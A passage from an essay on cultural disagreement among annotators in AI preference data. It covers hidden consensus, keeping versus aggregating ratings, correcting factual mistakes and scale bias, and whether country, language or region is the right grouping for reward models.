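For 79% of the prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. The researchers use the term "hidden consensus" for acceptable responses that would lose a vote. However, participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting that share at random would have produced the same pattern for about 80% of prompts. The 79% figure is therefore not evidence of shared cultural perspectives, although the participants' written reasons provide some.

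Individual participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time. If the same held for the visa pair, the 40% of users who dislike the pooled result might lose very little. A developer could find out by asking annotators whether they would also accept the response they didn't choose. If strict annotators found A unacceptable and lenient annotators accepted both, the developer would have a good reason to choose B, even if most of the pool were lenient.

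Discarding disagreement can also weaken training. Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced the toxicity of the trained models by 0.242 on their measure, compared with 0.158 when they kept only the majority rating. Averaging the ratings worked nearly as well as keeping all of them (0.229). Using only the responses on which all raters agreed reduced toxicity by just 0.039, but this left very little data because raters disagreed about 85% of the time.

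### Which differences to correct

How a developer should treat a disagreement depends on its cause. Some annotators may prefer B because they think the assistant chose to trust the old paragraph, when its system prompt had told it to. The developer can correct this factual mistake by showing them the prompt and asking again. The reward model should receive the prompt too, or the new labels will depend on hidden context.

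Showing annotators the prompt may not be enough, since the readers at Duke knew the essay was assigned and still misjudged its writer. A developer can also test the assistant without the paragraph. If it then gives the correct rule, annotators who thought it believed the old rule have a clear reason to change their minds.

Even if showing annotators the prompt widened the gap between countries, that would not be a reason to hide it, because agreement is not worth preserving if it depends on annotators not knowing what the model was told.

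Other differences would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. The Japanese students who held the new school principal partly responsible knew that he had arrived after the poisoning, but they had a different view of what a leader should answer for. Whether an AI company should answer for what its users paste in is a similar question of values. A developer who treats one country's answer as an error and removes it from the data is taking a side, perhaps without noticing.

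A developer who keeps such labels need not follow them everywhere. Gârbacea proposes that tone, format and level of detail may vary between users, while factual accuracy and safety-critical information must stay the same for everyone. In the visa pair, whether the traveller needs a visa is a fact, so if the assistant can check the current rule, it should state it however annotators vote, though it can vary how bluntly it corrects the traveller. It is harder to say how much the assistant should doubt a document it cannot check, and the annotators' values have a legitimate role in that judgment.

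Differences in how people use a scale are the easiest to remove. If annotators in one country give every mistake, including spelling mistakes, 20 more points than annotators elsewhere, the developer can subtract the 20 points. The developer should estimate this gap from items that do not involve fault, so that the correction does not remove real differences in blame.

Differences that remain after these corrections could still reflect carelessness or poor translation rather than values. Oh and colleagues give a label less weight the more strongly it contradicts the global model, reasoning that it is more likely to be a mistake. That makes sense for random errors, but their method would also discount a sincere disagreement about responsibility that contradicted the model just as strongly. Asking the same annotators again a few weeks later would be a fairer test, because careless answers should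 change more often than sincere ones.

### Are countries the right groups?

Several of these methods require knowing which group a person belongs to. Country is the most convenient grouping, and some evidence supports using it. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the answers of ten language models with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, on 47 questions about values and opinions. Country explained about as much of the variation in how closely the models matched people's answers as 15 other characteristics combined, including education, income and religion. Country and the other characteristics together explained considerably more than either did alone.

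Developers therefore miss a good deal whether they record only country or ignore it. The study concerns how well models match people's stated values, so it doesn't show how much country matters for judgements of fault. Wightman and colleagues also describe a long dispute among survey researchers, some of whom argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, while others defend nations as powerful cultural units.

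Language is a poor substitute for country. In *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) collected examples of preferred and discouraged behaviour for all 22 members of the Arab League. Preferred behaviour around alcohol ranges from strict avoidance in Saudi Arabia and Libya to fairly liberal norms in Lebanon. A single reward model for Arabic would blur these differences.

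However, their data do not show how opinions differ within each country. A language model wrote the pairs from sources such as travel blogs and embassy advice, and two or three experts per country checked the test items. Such data describe what a country supposedly approves of. A dataset about fault made in the same way could turn the average finding for Japan or India into a rule that many Japanese or Indian people would reject.

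An average can also hide deep divisions within a country. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians, of whom 49% supported continued privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous groups) and 48% preferred equal treatment regardless of race or religion. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. Labels for a single Malaysian reward model would be almost evenly split, so the view it favored would depend on how many annotators were recruited in each region.
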